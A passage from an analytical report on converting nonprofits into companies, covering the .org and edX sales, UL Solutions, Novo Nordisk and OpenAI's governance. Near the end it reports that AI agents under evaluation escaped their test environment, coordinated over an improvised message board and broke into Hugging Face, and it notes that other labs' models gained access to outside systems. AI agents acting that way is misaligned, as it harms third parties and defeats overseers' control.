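The first letter of concern reached ICANN two days after the announcement, and more than thirty others followed. Protesters delivered a petition to ICANN's Los Angeles offices in January 2020. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR, called the deal's secrecy "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).

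Ethos and PIR responded with commitments that they offered to write into the registry contract. They would limit price rises until June 2027, two years before the contract was due to end. A new Stewardship Council would be able to veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and users' data. They also promised a fund of unspecified size for projects that would benefit .org users.

PIR was a Pennsylvania corporation, so the authorities there had to review its conversion into a for-profit company. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised ICANN as a California charity. On 15 April 2020, just before ICANN's board was due to decide on the sale, he told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and that he would take whatever action was necessary to protect nonprofits. The board dropped the decision from its agenda. Domain Name Wire observed that Becerra,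 unlike the deal's other opponents, had enforcement power.

The board refused consent on 30 April. In its published reasons, ICANN objected that the loan would burden PIR for the benefit of the society, Ethos and the investors. Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR would not say exactly how much each investor would own. Ethos said it planned to keep PIR for ten years but was not bound to do so. PIR's board would have to approve the members of the Stewardship Council, so the owners could fill it with people who agreed with them. No one had shown that PIR needed to become a for-profit company to offer the improvements Ethos described. Pennsylvania had also not finished its review.

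ICANN's board treated the Internet Society's endowment as outside its remit and did not rule on whether $1.135 billion was a fair price. Maryland's insurance commissioner, by contrast, had rejected CareFirst's conversion partly because the price was too low.

ICANN said that Becerra's letter supported its decision but did not determine it. The objections about debt and ownership were serious enough to justify a refusal without his letter. But ten months earlier ICANN had lifted the price cap despite almost unanimous opposition, so public protest was probably not enough to make it refuse. Gizmodo cites a report in The Register, a technology news site, that the letter had unnerved ICANN.

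PIR could have applied again after getting approval in Pennsylvania, but the society kept PIR. About a year later Ethos bought a controlling stake in Donuts, a commercial registry company, according to ccTLD.ru's *Ethos Capital acquires Donuts controlling stake*.

### Why Harvard and MIT sold edX

Harvard and MIT launched edX in 2012 and made it a nonprofit partly to counter Coursera and Udacity, two companies founded by Stanford computer scientists. By 2021, 39 million people had used its courses, according to Harvard Magazine's *edX Exit* (2021). But edX lost $17.4 million in its 2020 financial year on revenue of $84.7 million. Coursera raised more than half a billion dollars from a share offering in March 2021, and it took in more revenue in a single quarter than edX did in its whole 2020 financial year.

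2U, a listed company that ran online degrees for universities, agreed to buy edX for $800 million in cash and borrowed $475 million to help fund the purchase. It hoped that some of edX's users would enrol in the full-price degrees it managed, which would reduce its spending on student recruitment.

The sellers' best argument was that edX could no longer compete and that selling it would pay for work it had neglected. MIT said in MIT News' *FAQs on agreement to sell edX to 2U, Inc* that rivals were using investors' money to improve their platforms and attract students and universities. The edX board had compared other options with an investment adviser's help. Most edX users already had a degree, although one of the founders' main goals had been to reach people without access to higher education. A new charity, funded by the sale, could concentrate on those people.

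edX's losses did not force a sale. Harvard and MIT, two of the richest universities in the world, had each put in $40 million and could have covered losses of that size for years. Matching Coursera's spending would have cost far more. They could also have run a smaller site without trying to match it, though partner universities might have moved their courses to a site with more students.

Most professors had no say before the announcement because, MIT said, confidentiality was standard in deals with listed companies. Inside Higher Ed reported that Krishna Rajagopal, a physicist and former dean for distance learning at MIT, gave up an administrative post in protest. Some universities that had paid dues to edX complained that they would get no share of the $800 million. *Close of the edX/2U transaction* (Schmidt, 2021) reports that the sale closed on 16 November 2021, after the Massachusetts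 attorney general and the state's highest court gave the required approvals.

### Promises that only the seller could enforce

2U promised that for five years it would keep a free "audit" track, which lets people follow a course without paying for a certificate. Over the same period, it would also honour edX's agreements with universities, respect their rights in their courses, protect learners' data and help improve Open edX, the open-source software behind the site.

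Under 2U's *Membership Interest Purchase Agreement* (2021), only the charity that had sold edX could enforce these promises, through a slow procedure:

1. The charity had to notify 2U within six months of learning of a breach, or lose the claim.
2. 2U then had 45 days to fix the problem or explain why it disagreed.
3. If the dispute continued, a joint committee, then 2U's chief executive and the charity's board, and finally a mediator would try to settle it.
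4. Only then could the charity ask a court to order 2U to comply.

The agreement gave no rights to learners or to the other universities, although the universities still had their own contracts with edX. 2U also had to try to keep edX in a public benefit company. That added little protection, because only shareholders can enforce such a company's public duties, and 2U owned all of edX.

2U also had to report on its promises every year. MIT had announced a free audit track for every course, but said professors could choose whether to offer one. 2U's *Our Mission Commitments* (2023) describes "most" of its open courses as free or low-cost. It doesn't give the number of courses without a free track, so readers could not tell whether 2U had kept the promise. It does report that 2U launched more than 500 new free courses in 2022.

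### Bankruptcy and after

2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024, less than three years after the purchase. Higher Ed Dive reported that 2U had taken on much of its debt to buy edX and that demand for its services had fallen. In September, the court approved a plan that turned about $527 million of debt into new shares and cancelled the existing ones. The new owners included the investment firms Mudrick Capital, Blantyre Capital and Bayside Capital, according to Weil, the law firm that advised the lenders.

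The edX site survived, and *A New Chapter in a Lifelong Mission* (Agarwal, 2026), by its founder, reports that it had reached over 100 million people and offered more than 5,300 programmes. These totals include paid programmes and don't show how many people still learned for free. The promises expired on 16 November 2026, so the purchase agreement no longer obliges 2U to offer a free track. 2U's final annual report is not due until January 2027.

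The charity lost nothing in the bankruptcy because it had taken cash. If it had accepted shares, as SDC's charity did, the court's plan would have wiped them out.

After repaying loans from the two universities and covering other costs, the charity had about $700 million. It kept ownership of Open edX and in 2023 took the name Axim Collaborative. Harvard and MIT must use the money for a public educational purpose, according to Harvard Magazine's *Axim Online Education Venture Debuts* (2023). Almost two years after the sale, Class Central complained in *Axim Collaborative* that details of the spending were "still scant". According to Times Higher Education's *After pioneering edX, Harvard and MIT tackle online access afresh* (2024), by February 2024 Axim was making grants, mainly to help low-income and older or part-time students get into college and finish, while preserving most of the capital.

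If Axim spends 5% of its money a year, it can pay out about $35 million. The old edX spent roughly $102 million in its 2020 financial year (its revenue plus its loss), but much of that went on running and marketing a website for people who already had degrees. Axim's grants may do more for the students edX failed to reach, but they depend on other institutions to teach those students, much as the California foundations that received Blue Cross's value depended on clinics.

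### Why one sale failed and the other succeeded

Outside authorities could veto either sale, but only the .org sale was blocked. The finances of the two nonprofits probably explain much of the difference. PIR was profitable, so ICANN could refuse the sale knowing that .org would carry on as before. If the Massachusetts authorities had refused the other sale, edX would have remained a charity that was losing money, with owners who no longer wanted to fund it.

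The users also differed in how well they could organise. The owners of .org addresses included thousands of established organisations with staff, lawyers and associations to speak for them. Associations Now (2020) credits associations and nonprofits, as well as the attorney general, with persuading ICANN's board. Most edX learners were individuals who took a few courses and had little reason to organise. The universities were organised, but they could leave instead of fighting the sale. MIT was already building its own site on Open edX, and its professors could move their courses there.

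Enforcement might have been stronger for .org than it was for edX. Ethos offered to put its commitments into a public contract with ICANN, which was independent of both buyer and seller, whereas edX's learners had to rely on a charity run by the two universities that had sold the site. ICANN did not want to enforce the commitments, saying it was unreasonable to expect it to police PIR's relations with its users so that Ethos could have its preferred corporate structure.

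2U's bankruptcy gives some support to ICANN's fear of debt. The comparison is loose, because 2U was losing university clients while PIR collected steady renewal fees. But lenders ended up owning edX before the five years were over, and ICANN had worried about the same kind of change, in which control of an organisation passes to people who never negotiated its promises.

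## Companies owned by foundations: UL Solutions and Novo Nordisk

The charity that sold edX took cash and had to rely on a contract to protect the free courses. A nonprofit can instead move its business into a company, sell some of the shares and keep most of the votes. The American nonprofit Underwriters Laboratories (UL) did this with its product safety testing business. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk in a similar way.

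### Why manufacturers pay for safety tests

UL began in 1894 as part of the Underwriters Electrical Bureau, a nonprofit backed by insurers who paid for fires caused by faulty wiring. Manufacturers' fees later became its main income. A toaster manufacturer, for example, sends samples to UL, whose engineers test them against a published standard. If the samples pass, the manufacturer can print the UL Mark on its toasters and pays for continuing factory inspections. Retailers, insurers and building inspectors often insist on such a mark, and federal rules require one for much of the electrical equipment used in workplaces.

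Under this arrangement, a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. This was little threat to UL while federal workplace rules named only UL and one other laboratory, but in 1988 the government began accepting any laboratory that met its criteria.

UL's charitable status was also in doubt long before it had shareholders. In 1943 a federal appeals court denied it a tax exemption, largely because its work served the manufacturers and insurers who used it. Congress added "testing for public safety" to the list of exempt purposes in 1954.

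### From nonprofit to listed company

In 2012 the nonprofit moved its testing, inspection and certification work into a for-profit subsidiary, now called UL Solutions. In 2021 it moved the writing of safety standards into a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, which holds the shares in UL Solutions. The original nonprofit, renamed UL Research Institutes, kept the scientific research and controls UL Standards & Engagement.

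UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. According to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2024), UL Standards & Engagement sold 38.87 million shares at $28 each, and UL Solutions received none of the proceeds. So the usual argument for going to investors, that a business needs their capital to compete, does not explain this sale. The listing did give the company shares it could use to pay staff and buy other firms.

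The nonprofit has sold shares three more times. Latham & Watkins also handled the September 2024 sale, and UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) gives the terms of the December 2025 sale. The nonprofit's later holdings show that the banks used their options to buy extra shares in both sales, so the table includes those shares. The last sale was to UL Solutions itself, which was about to issue new shares to help pay for a $350 million software business, according to secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026).

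| Date | Shares sold | Price per share | Total before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 38.9 million | $28.00 | $1,088 million |
| September 2024 | 23.0 million | $49.00 | $1,127 million |
| December 2025 | 14.4 million | $78.00 | $1,121 million |
| November 2026 | 1.6 million | $79.18 | $130 million |

The share sales raised about $3.5 billion, and the nonprofit also received dividends of about $18 million a quarter in 2025. The nonprofit decides how to spend the sale proceeds, and UL Solutions tells investors only that share sales may fund its parent's public-safety mission. UL Research Institutes studies hazards such as lithium-ion battery fires.

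UL Standards & Engagement still has about 122 million shares, or 61% of UL Solutions, worth nearly $10 billion, if it sold nothing else between March and November 2026. It has been able to sell gradually at rising prices, whereas SDC's foundation waited eleven years to sell its company. Most of UL Standards & Engagement's remaining wealth still depends on UL Solutions.

### How extra votes work

UL Solutions has two classes of shares with the same right to dividends. Investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. The nonprofit holds all the Class B shares, which have ten. If an owner holds a fraction c of all the shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else holds Class A, the owner's fraction of the votes is

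10c / (10c + 1 − c).

Each Class B share in UL Solutions carries ten times the votes of a Class A share, so the nonprofit that owns the Class B shares has a majority of the votes as long as it holds more than 1/11, or about 9.1%, of all shares. According to the company's *Proxy Statement*, the nonprofit held 123.8 million Class B shares in March 2026, and investors held 77.4 million Class A shares. The nonprofit therefore had 61.5% of the capital and 94.1% of the votes.

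The extra votes end on 16 April 2031, when every Class B share becomes a Class A share, or earlier if the nonprofit's holding falls below 56,395,500 Class B shares. If the total number of shares stayed the same, a holding exactly at that threshold would carry 28% of the capital and almost 80% of the votes. If the nonprofit then sold one more share, its share of the votes would also fall to 28%.

If the nonprofit keeps its present stake until 2031, it will still have a majority of the votes at one vote per share. But it could then sell only about 22 million shares before falling below half, fewer than it sold in September 2024. Selling more than that to diversify its endowment would mean giving up control of the tester.

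### New pressures on the tester

UL's customers already paid for their own tests when it was a nonprofit, so the 2012 change did not create that conflict. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much such payments matter in a 2013 study of 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Neither UL's old charitable status nor its present ownership separates the tester from the payer in this way.

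The listing did add new incentives. In March 2026 UL Solutions' chief executive held about 297,000 shares, worth about $24 million at the November 2026 price. The company has also set aside up to 25 million shares for staff, directors and an employee purchase plan. These people fit the Harvard chapter's description of superstakeholders because they gain when the business grows.

Some of the people who govern the nonprofits also have a financial stake in UL Solutions. Four of the company's twelve directors sit on the board of UL Research Institutes, and two of those four also sit on the board of UL Standards & Engagement. The company pays its outside directors partly in shares and expects each to build up a holding worth five times the annual cash fee. One trustee of UL Research Institutes held more than 79,000 shares, worth over $6 million. Overlapping boards help a parent monitor its company,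 but SDC's rule that trustees could not own shares would have avoided this conflict of interest.

In some ways UL Solutions is well placed to resist a customer that wants an easy pass. It has more than 80,000 customers, so none has the power over it that the Air Force had over SDC. It keeps about 99% of its largest accounts, and its mark would be worth little if people stopped trusting it. But high retention could mean that customers find the tests easy to pass. To show whether the tests became more lenient, researchers would need failure rates and recalls of certified products from before and after 2012, and the same figures for rival laboratories.

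UL Solutions warns investors that its nonprofit parents may publish research that reflects badly on customers' products, or set standards that force customers to redesign them. The warning suggests that the nonprofits are still free to do such work. But UL Standards & Engagement has a large financial interest in how its standards affect UL Solutions. It owns a stake of nearly $10 billion in the company, which also pays it $22 million a year for access to its standards. A strict standard could lower the value of that stake by driving away customers, or raise it by creating more testing work.

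As long as the nonprofit holds at least 25% of the votes, the company also needs its consent for certain decisions, including mergers, large purchases or sales, a new chief executive and entry into a major new line of business. None of these consent rights covers how strictly the company tests. The nonprofit could still use its votes to replace the directors, but only if it noticed that standards were slipping.

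### Novo Nordisk and a permanent majority

Novo Nordisk formed in 1989 from two Danish insulin makers that had competed since the 1920s. Its foundation's control has no end date. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the shares that carry extra votes, which it holds through a wholly owned investment company, Novo Holdings.

Suppose Novo Nordisk had only 100 shares. About 24 would be A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the other 76, the B shares. Novo Holdings has all the A shares and about four of the B shares:

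- Its A shares have 24 × 10 = 240 votes.
- Its B shares have 4 votes.
- All the shares together have 240 + 76 = 316 votes.

It therefore has 244 of the 316 votes, or 77%, with only 28% of the capital. A hostile bidder like the one in Hart and Zingales's model could buy every share that investors own and still not control the company. OpenAI's nonprofit also holds special shares. At Anthropic, special shares let a trust elect most of the board. Under the company's 2026 filing to go public, a single share gives the founders just over half the votes on most other matters.

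The foundation's two purposes are to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of its companies and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The dividends it receives have made it one of the world's richest charities and a major funder of Danish medical research. Neither purpose obliges Novo Nordisk to sell medicines cheaply. In 2024 a US Senate committee put the monthly list price of Ozempic, the company's diabetes drug, at $969 in the United States and $59 in Germany. Novo Nordisk blamed the American system of rebates to middlemen, which does make list prices misleading, but any drug company with ordinary shareholders could have given the same answer.

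In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had more than halved in a year. The company replaced its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts. The foundation then demanded faster changes to the board than the chair and the other independent directors would accept, and seven of them left. In November the foundation used its majority of the votes to make its own chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, the company's chair as well.

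The foundation had good reason to step in, because its purpose includes the stability of the business. Its actions look much like those of any determined controlling shareholder in a commercial crisis.

### What researchers have found

Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses, including those behind Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk, so researchers can study them as a group. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of this work. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies kept the same owner for longer than other companies, replaced their leaders less often, managed their finances more cautiously and survived longer. Advocates often cite a survival rate of about 60% after forty years, against about 10% for other companies.

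This stability does not seem to have cost Danish firms much profit. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes foundation-owned firms generally as relatively successful. However, Joern Block and colleagues (2020) compared German firms and found the foundation-owned ones less profitable, so the Danish result may not hold everywhere.

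The survival figures probably overstate the effect of foundation ownership. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. When a rival absorbs a company, that company may also disappear from the records even though its factories and staff carry on. Foundation-owned firms are harder to buy, so they would appear to last longer even if they were no better managed. Danish law also supports the structure, because a public authority supervises these foundations and must approve changes to their statutes.

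Researchers also differ on how close a foundation should be to its company. According to the Harvard chapter, some evidence suggests that distance between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps restrain commercial motives. Other studies suggest that the companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. These findings are compatible if directors take a strong interest in the company without helping to run it. With shared directors at UL and a shared chair at Novo Nordisk, the foundations' directors have a strong interest in the companies but not much distance from their managers.

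### Why the United States has so few

The Harvard chapter notes that very few American companies have had nonprofit owners since the 1970s. The main cause is the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Congress believed that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies, and that some of these foundations gave little to charity. Under the act, a private foundation and its insiders, such as its main donors and their relatives, can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares together. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and then 200% if it still does not sell.

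Private foundations usually get their money from one family or company. The limits do not generally apply to charities with broad public support, which is why the Mozilla Foundation can own all of the Mozilla Corporation. The tax code also exempts organisations that test for public safety, and UL's nonprofit originally qualified for its exemption by doing this work.

In 2018 Congress added an exception that suited Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation can now own a whole company on four main conditions:

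- It holds all the voting shares and did not buy them.
- The company gives all its profits to charity, apart from a reasonable reserve.
- The main donors and their families do not work for the company or help to run it.
- Most of the foundation's board is independent of the company and of those families.

This arrangement works for a profitable maker of salad dressing but would help a research company much less. A business that needs billions of dollars from investors can't easily give away its profits, and it would have to raise the money without offering anyone a vote.

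### Survival and purpose

The Danish evidence supports the claim that foundation ownership helps a company last and stay independent. It is much weaker evidence that foundation ownership keeps a company to a particular purpose. Thomsen and colleagues measured ownership, leadership, finance and survival, and a firm could do well on all of these while abandoning the work its founder cared about. That may not matter for a brewery, but a safety tester that passed dangerous products would be a failure however long it lasted.

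Some scholars think foundation owners are better at preserving a mission, but the Harvard chapter reports mixed opinion on how well the structure lasts. Because its votes are concentrated, a foundation can refuse a profitable change that ordinary shareholders would accept. Whether it does depends on what its statutes require and who sits on its board.

The owner may also decide to sell. UL Solutions warns investors that its parent could sell a controlling stake privately to an unknown buyer. A charitable trust that funds a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania controlled the chocolate company Hershey through shares with extra votes. In 2002 its trustees looked for a buyer for the company because they wanted to diversify the trust's investments, as the Internet Society later did. The town of Hershey protested, the state's attorney general went to court, and a judge temporarily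 blocked any sale. The trustees then turned down an offer of about $12 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. The extra votes had protected Hershey from hostile bidders, but an outside authority had to stop the trust itself from selling.

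## OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with no company and no investors. Its leaders reorganised it in 2019 and again in 2025 to raise money. Both times they added safeguards for its original purpose, but in 2025 they also removed some of the earlier ones. The nonprofit now controls the company with a minority of the shares, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk.

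### From donations to capped returns

OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to pay for AI research that would benefit the public, to share the technology openly where appropriate, and not to operate for anyone's private gain. The founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave about $130 million. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity".

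In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. AGI here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

In March 2019, with the cost of training large models rising fast, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors had lower caps, which OpenAI did not fully disclose. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary, and investors had to accept in writing that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake.

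Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and, according to The Decoder, more than $13 billion in total by October 2025. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

The cap on returns was generous. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, or roughly ten times its investment. A cap of 100 times the investment would have limited Microsoft's return only if OpenAI had become far more valuable.

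### Five days in November 2023

Employees also received claims on the subsidiary's profits, and OpenAI sometimes let them sell some to outside investors. In November 2023 it was preparing a sale that valued the business at about $86 billion.

On Friday 17 November, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, learned of it minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chairman.

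The directors had all the legal power they needed, but Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. If it had hired OpenAI's staff, it could have rebuilt most of the laboratory and left the nonprofit in control of very little. The pending share sale gave employees a financial reason to sign, as the theory of superstakeholders predicts, though it may not have been their main reason.

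Altman's dismissal and return are weaker evidence that commercial interests overrode safety than they first appear. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. If so, the breakdown of trust was hard to separate from concern about safety.

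### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors soon made restructuring a condition of funding. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion, reportedly on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025, and reportedly could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

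In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would in effect have become a conversion foundation, keeping some shares and hiring staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a reported value of $30 billion for those shares, between 9% and 19% of the company.

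In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI's board refused. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and may have mainly wanted to obstruct the plan, but his bid made $30 billion harder to defend as a fair price.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, made a different objection in an open letter that April. It argued that the charity existed to make sure AGI was safe and benefited everyone, and that no sum of money could replace the charity's control over the company most likely to build AGI. Kaus had reasoned similarly about the hospital in Los Angeles.

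On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The campaigners supplied arguments, but only the two officials could readily have sued the nonprofit over them. OpenAI did not concede that its first plan had been unlawful. Ten days after the announcement, it responded to a petition against the restructuring by telling Bonta that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so (OpenAI, 2025).

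### Did the mission need investors?

OpenAI's main defence is that its mission required more capital than donors could supply. Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the revised restructuring would let OpenAI raise "the capital required to accomplish our mission". OpenAI had argued in December 2024 that investors would not provide money on this scale without ordinary shares and a simpler structure.

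The funding figures support the first claim, since Microsoft alone invested about 100 times as much as all the donors combined. If OpenAI had to build the most advanced systems itself to make them safe, it could not have done so on donations. Its founders had not clearly committed it to that strategy, though a charity that only funded research would have had little say over how companies built AGI.

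The argument does not show that nonprofit control had to end. OpenAI kept that control and continued to raise money at much higher valuations. By December 2026 it was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it expected, but the target was still two and a half times its value at the restructuring. Investors may well have insisted on removing the caps, but they were evidently willing to accept a charity choosing the directors.

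### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The table uses Not For Private Gain's comparison with the previous structure.

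| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the subsidiary | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, approves safety decisions |
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

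Microsoft also gained from the last change. It now has rights to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032, and an independent panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has built AGI.

Whether 26% was a fair exchange for the profits above the caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total eventually available to the owners, and C the most that all the capped investors and employees together could ever have taken. Ignoring its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old terms once V passed C. It now receives 0.26V, if later share issues don't dilute it. The old terms would have paid more only if

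V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C / 0.74, or about 1.35C.

If C were $2 trillion, for example, the nonprofit would be better off under the new terms unless the owners' total passed $2.7 trillion. The change gave the nonprofit much more money if outcomes were ordinary, but less in the extraordinary cases for which OpenAI had designed the caps. Outsiders can't calculate the effect accurately because OpenAI has not disclosed C. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

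A warrant restores some of what the foundation lost in the extreme cases by giving it extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. The danger seems modest, because a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of only about 17% a year and, according to OpenAI, the payment depends on the price at the end of the period. The foundation's 26% stake gives it a more immediate reason to want growth.

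*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described the foundation's first uses of its new resources. The nonprofit had done little philanthropy before, so this is a gain for the public, and it came without the eleven-year wait that SDC's foundation had.

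### The memorandum with California

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in exchange for commitments from OpenAI. The fullest statement of these commitments is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page contract that neither side can end alone.

The foundation's power comes from a special class of shares called Class N. While the foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the business or a material part of it, issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, give other shares a vote in electing directors. Because Class N is separate from the 26% stake, the OpenAI Foundation could sell that whole stake and still choose the board, unlike UL's nonprofit owner.

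On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against other interests as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director.

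Everyone on the foundation's board at the time except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". Under the memorandum, OpenAI had one year to have at least one other director who served only the foundation.

Bonta gained the right to regular meetings and to 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The memorandum doesn't let him block these changes, though he could go to court during the 21 days. In hospital conversions, notice alone had no visible effect. At OpenAI, the outside veto ended when the deal closed, and only the foundation now holds a veto.

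### Two readings of the foundation's power

OpenAI says that its nonprofit is still in control and that its structure protects the mission more strongly than any other in the industry. Critics respond that this control means little when nearly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. The memorandum supports OpenAI on some points and its critics on others.

It favours OpenAI on appointments, because only the foundation can appoint directors. Other shareholders can still help remove them: *Not For Private Gain* found in OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss directors, up to a third of them in any year. The foundation's 26% stake would not be enough to block such a vote if all the other shareholders combined, but the foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could therefore put pressure on the foundation's directors but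 not replace them with their own.

The memorandum also answers part of the objection about overlapping boards. Campaigners argue that the same people owe loyalty to the public at one meeting and to investors at the next. On safety and security, these directors face no such legal conflict, because they must ignore shareholders' returns even when acting for the company. They may still feel pressure to consider returns, and on other matters, such as prices, lobbying and spending on computers, they have to balance investors' interests against the public's.

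The critics have a stronger argument about where the line falls between safety and security issues and other decisions. The memorandum does not define safety and security issues, and for the committee's powers it refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. A contract to supply the military or a decision to train a larger model might or might not count as a safety and security issue, and people who direct the company will often decide which rule applies. The foundation's board could also give up the Class N shares altogether. Most of its members would vote on that while also serving as directors of the company, whose investors might want the shares given up.

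An outside expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the safety committee had a "pretty active role" on paper but called the overlap between the boards a big question. That seems right, because the foundation has enough legal power to overrule the company on safety, but the memorandum does little to ensure that the people who hold that power will want to use it.

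### How the safety committee has used its powers

The best evidence that they do comes from Kolter's sworn testimony in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he said the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by requesting more data, and that nobody had resisted. Delays like these cost a company money, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing which models were delayed and for how long.

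In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In May, OpenAI employees had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

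Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable. Nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused it, and the campaigners acknowledge that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems. But continuing the tests was clearly a safety decision, and the memorandum required the company to make such decisions without regard to investors. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it consulted the committee, which consists of part-time directors. The campaigners found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help these directors oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants.

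OpenAI acted more cautiously afterwards. It paused some training and testing of Astra, its next model, and said the committee would oversee the investigation. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, about five weeks after disclosing the attack.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger until it has adequate safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain notes that the second framework omits the promise to stop and mostly leaves out models used only inside the company. A document written for legal compliance may cover less, and the older framework remains in force. However, California's law lets the state penalise OpenAI for breaking the promises in the second framework but not the stronger ones in the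 first.

### The report card and a new director

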